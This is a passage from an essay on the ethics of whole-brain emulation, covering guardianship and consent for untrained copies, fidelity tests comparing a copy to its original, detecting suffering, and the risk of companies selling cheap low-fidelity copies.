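The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Gizmodo cites, compares the first conscious machines to impaired infants who have no one to represent them. An untrained copy would need a guardian, as a child does, because it could not understand decisions about its life or object to them. The guardian would also face choices that no parent does, such as whether to pause the copy, duplicate it or restore an earlier version. Sandberg asks whether emulations have a right to run at human speed, so that they can take part in the rest of society. A guardian would have to weigh that possible right against a faster upbringing.

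The company that owns the computer would make a poor guardian for an untrained copy, because it might want a useful worker as soon as possible. The original's family might not be much better. A widower who hoped to get his wife back could push the copy towards her career and tastes, when it might have preferred others.

Outsiders would also need a way to check how a guardian was behaving. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison or mistreat digital minds without anyone seeing it, and suggest an equivalent of child protection services with the power to inspect private computers. Chomanski, a philosopher who writes about the vulnerability of emulated minds, prefers competing institutions to one central body.

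Guardianship could not end at a set age, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience eighteen years in less than a week, before a court could hear its case. It would make more sense to end guardianship when the copy passed a test of whether it understood its own choices. A court could use the same test to let a damaged adult make some decisions and leave others to a guardian.

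The original would presumably have signed a consent form before the scan. If a psychological account of identity is right and the errors are slight, she agreed to something that would happen to her, as patients do before surgery. If the copy is an untrained learner, she agreed on behalf of someone who did not yet exist. That doesn't entitle other people to experiment on the copy, just as a mother's decision to have a child doesn't entitle them to experiment on the child. On a bodily account, every copy is a new person, so the same applies to all of them. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that only the original signed. An untrained copy would have no more reason to do so than a daughter has to honour her mother's contracts.

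The original could leave instructions, but these might conflict with what the copy wants. Suppose she wrote that she would rather die than forget her children, and the copy has forgotten them but enjoys its life and wants to continue it. Following her instructions would mean ending that life. It also matters how well she understood the risks. Sandberg compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, and nobody can give properly informed consent to a risk that no one can estimate.

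The copy could not make up for the lack of earlier consent by consenting later. Bradley and Saad point out that if engineers shape an emulation's values and then obtain its consent, that consent can't cover the shaping. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

### How to test a copy against its original

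Many of these decisions depend on knowing what the copy has lost. Testers could find out with the set of tests that Linssen and Koene propose, on which a faithful copy would score the same as the original, even where the original did badly. Some are standard psychology tests, such as the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink. Others would examine the simulated neurons directly, including how often they fire and whether they fire in step. Firing in step can be a sign that the simulation's time steps are too long.

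Testers would first need to give the original each test more than once, because her scores would vary. If they gave a perfect copy 100 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would fail about five.

Personal memories are harder to sample, because the original could write questions only about what came to mind, and those memories are probably the best rehearsed and the most likely to survive a bad scan. If the questions could be chosen at random from everything she knew, and the copy answered 300 of them correctly, testers could be fairly sure that it had lost less than 1 per cent of her knowledge. A copy that had lost 1 per cent would get all 300 right only 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

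Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient to show that a copy is faithful. A copy can match the original's score but have different faults, just as two people can make the same number of spelling mistakes in different words. A copy that engineers had trained to imitate the original might also pass. Linssen and Koene expect a copy's personality and goals to shift once it has left its biological body, so even a faithful copy might fail.

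The larger gap is in detecting suffering. Linssen and Koene note that there is no consensus on which mental capacity gives a being moral status. One test they cite from consciousness research checks whether someone understands film scenes. A newborn would fail it, and so would an untrained copy. Tests that rely on answers would also miss pain in a copy that can't speak or move.

Matching the original's faults can also conflict with the copy's welfare. If the original had chronic pain, a copy without it would be less accurate but better off. Engineers could give the copy virtual painkillers, as Sandberg suggests for emulated animals, and note the difference in its results.

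### The fear of cheap copies

Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulation at different quality levels. They fear that people who could not afford the better versions would have to live with mental or physical impairments, while rich people's copies thought faster and earned more. Competition might lower prices, but customers could not easily switch companies if their copies ran only on one company's hardware.

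A company would be strongly tempted to delete a copy's weakest synapses, since this might halve the number of chips the copy needs. If the company kept the full scan, it could restore those synapses later, though Linssen and Koene warn that running a copy at low fidelity for a long time might cause damage. Nobody could restore details that a cheap scan had missed, because the brain would be gone.

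Linssen and Koene suggest a legal minimum for fidelity, as a kind of human right, and rules on who is liable for defects. They also suggest that emulated people might own the hardware they run on, as the rest of us own our bodies. A minimum standard could price some people out, and a dying woman might reasonably prefer an impaired future to none. That is a good reason to let her accept errors small enough that the copy would still be her, but not a scan so poor that the copy would be someone else, who would have impairments they never chose.
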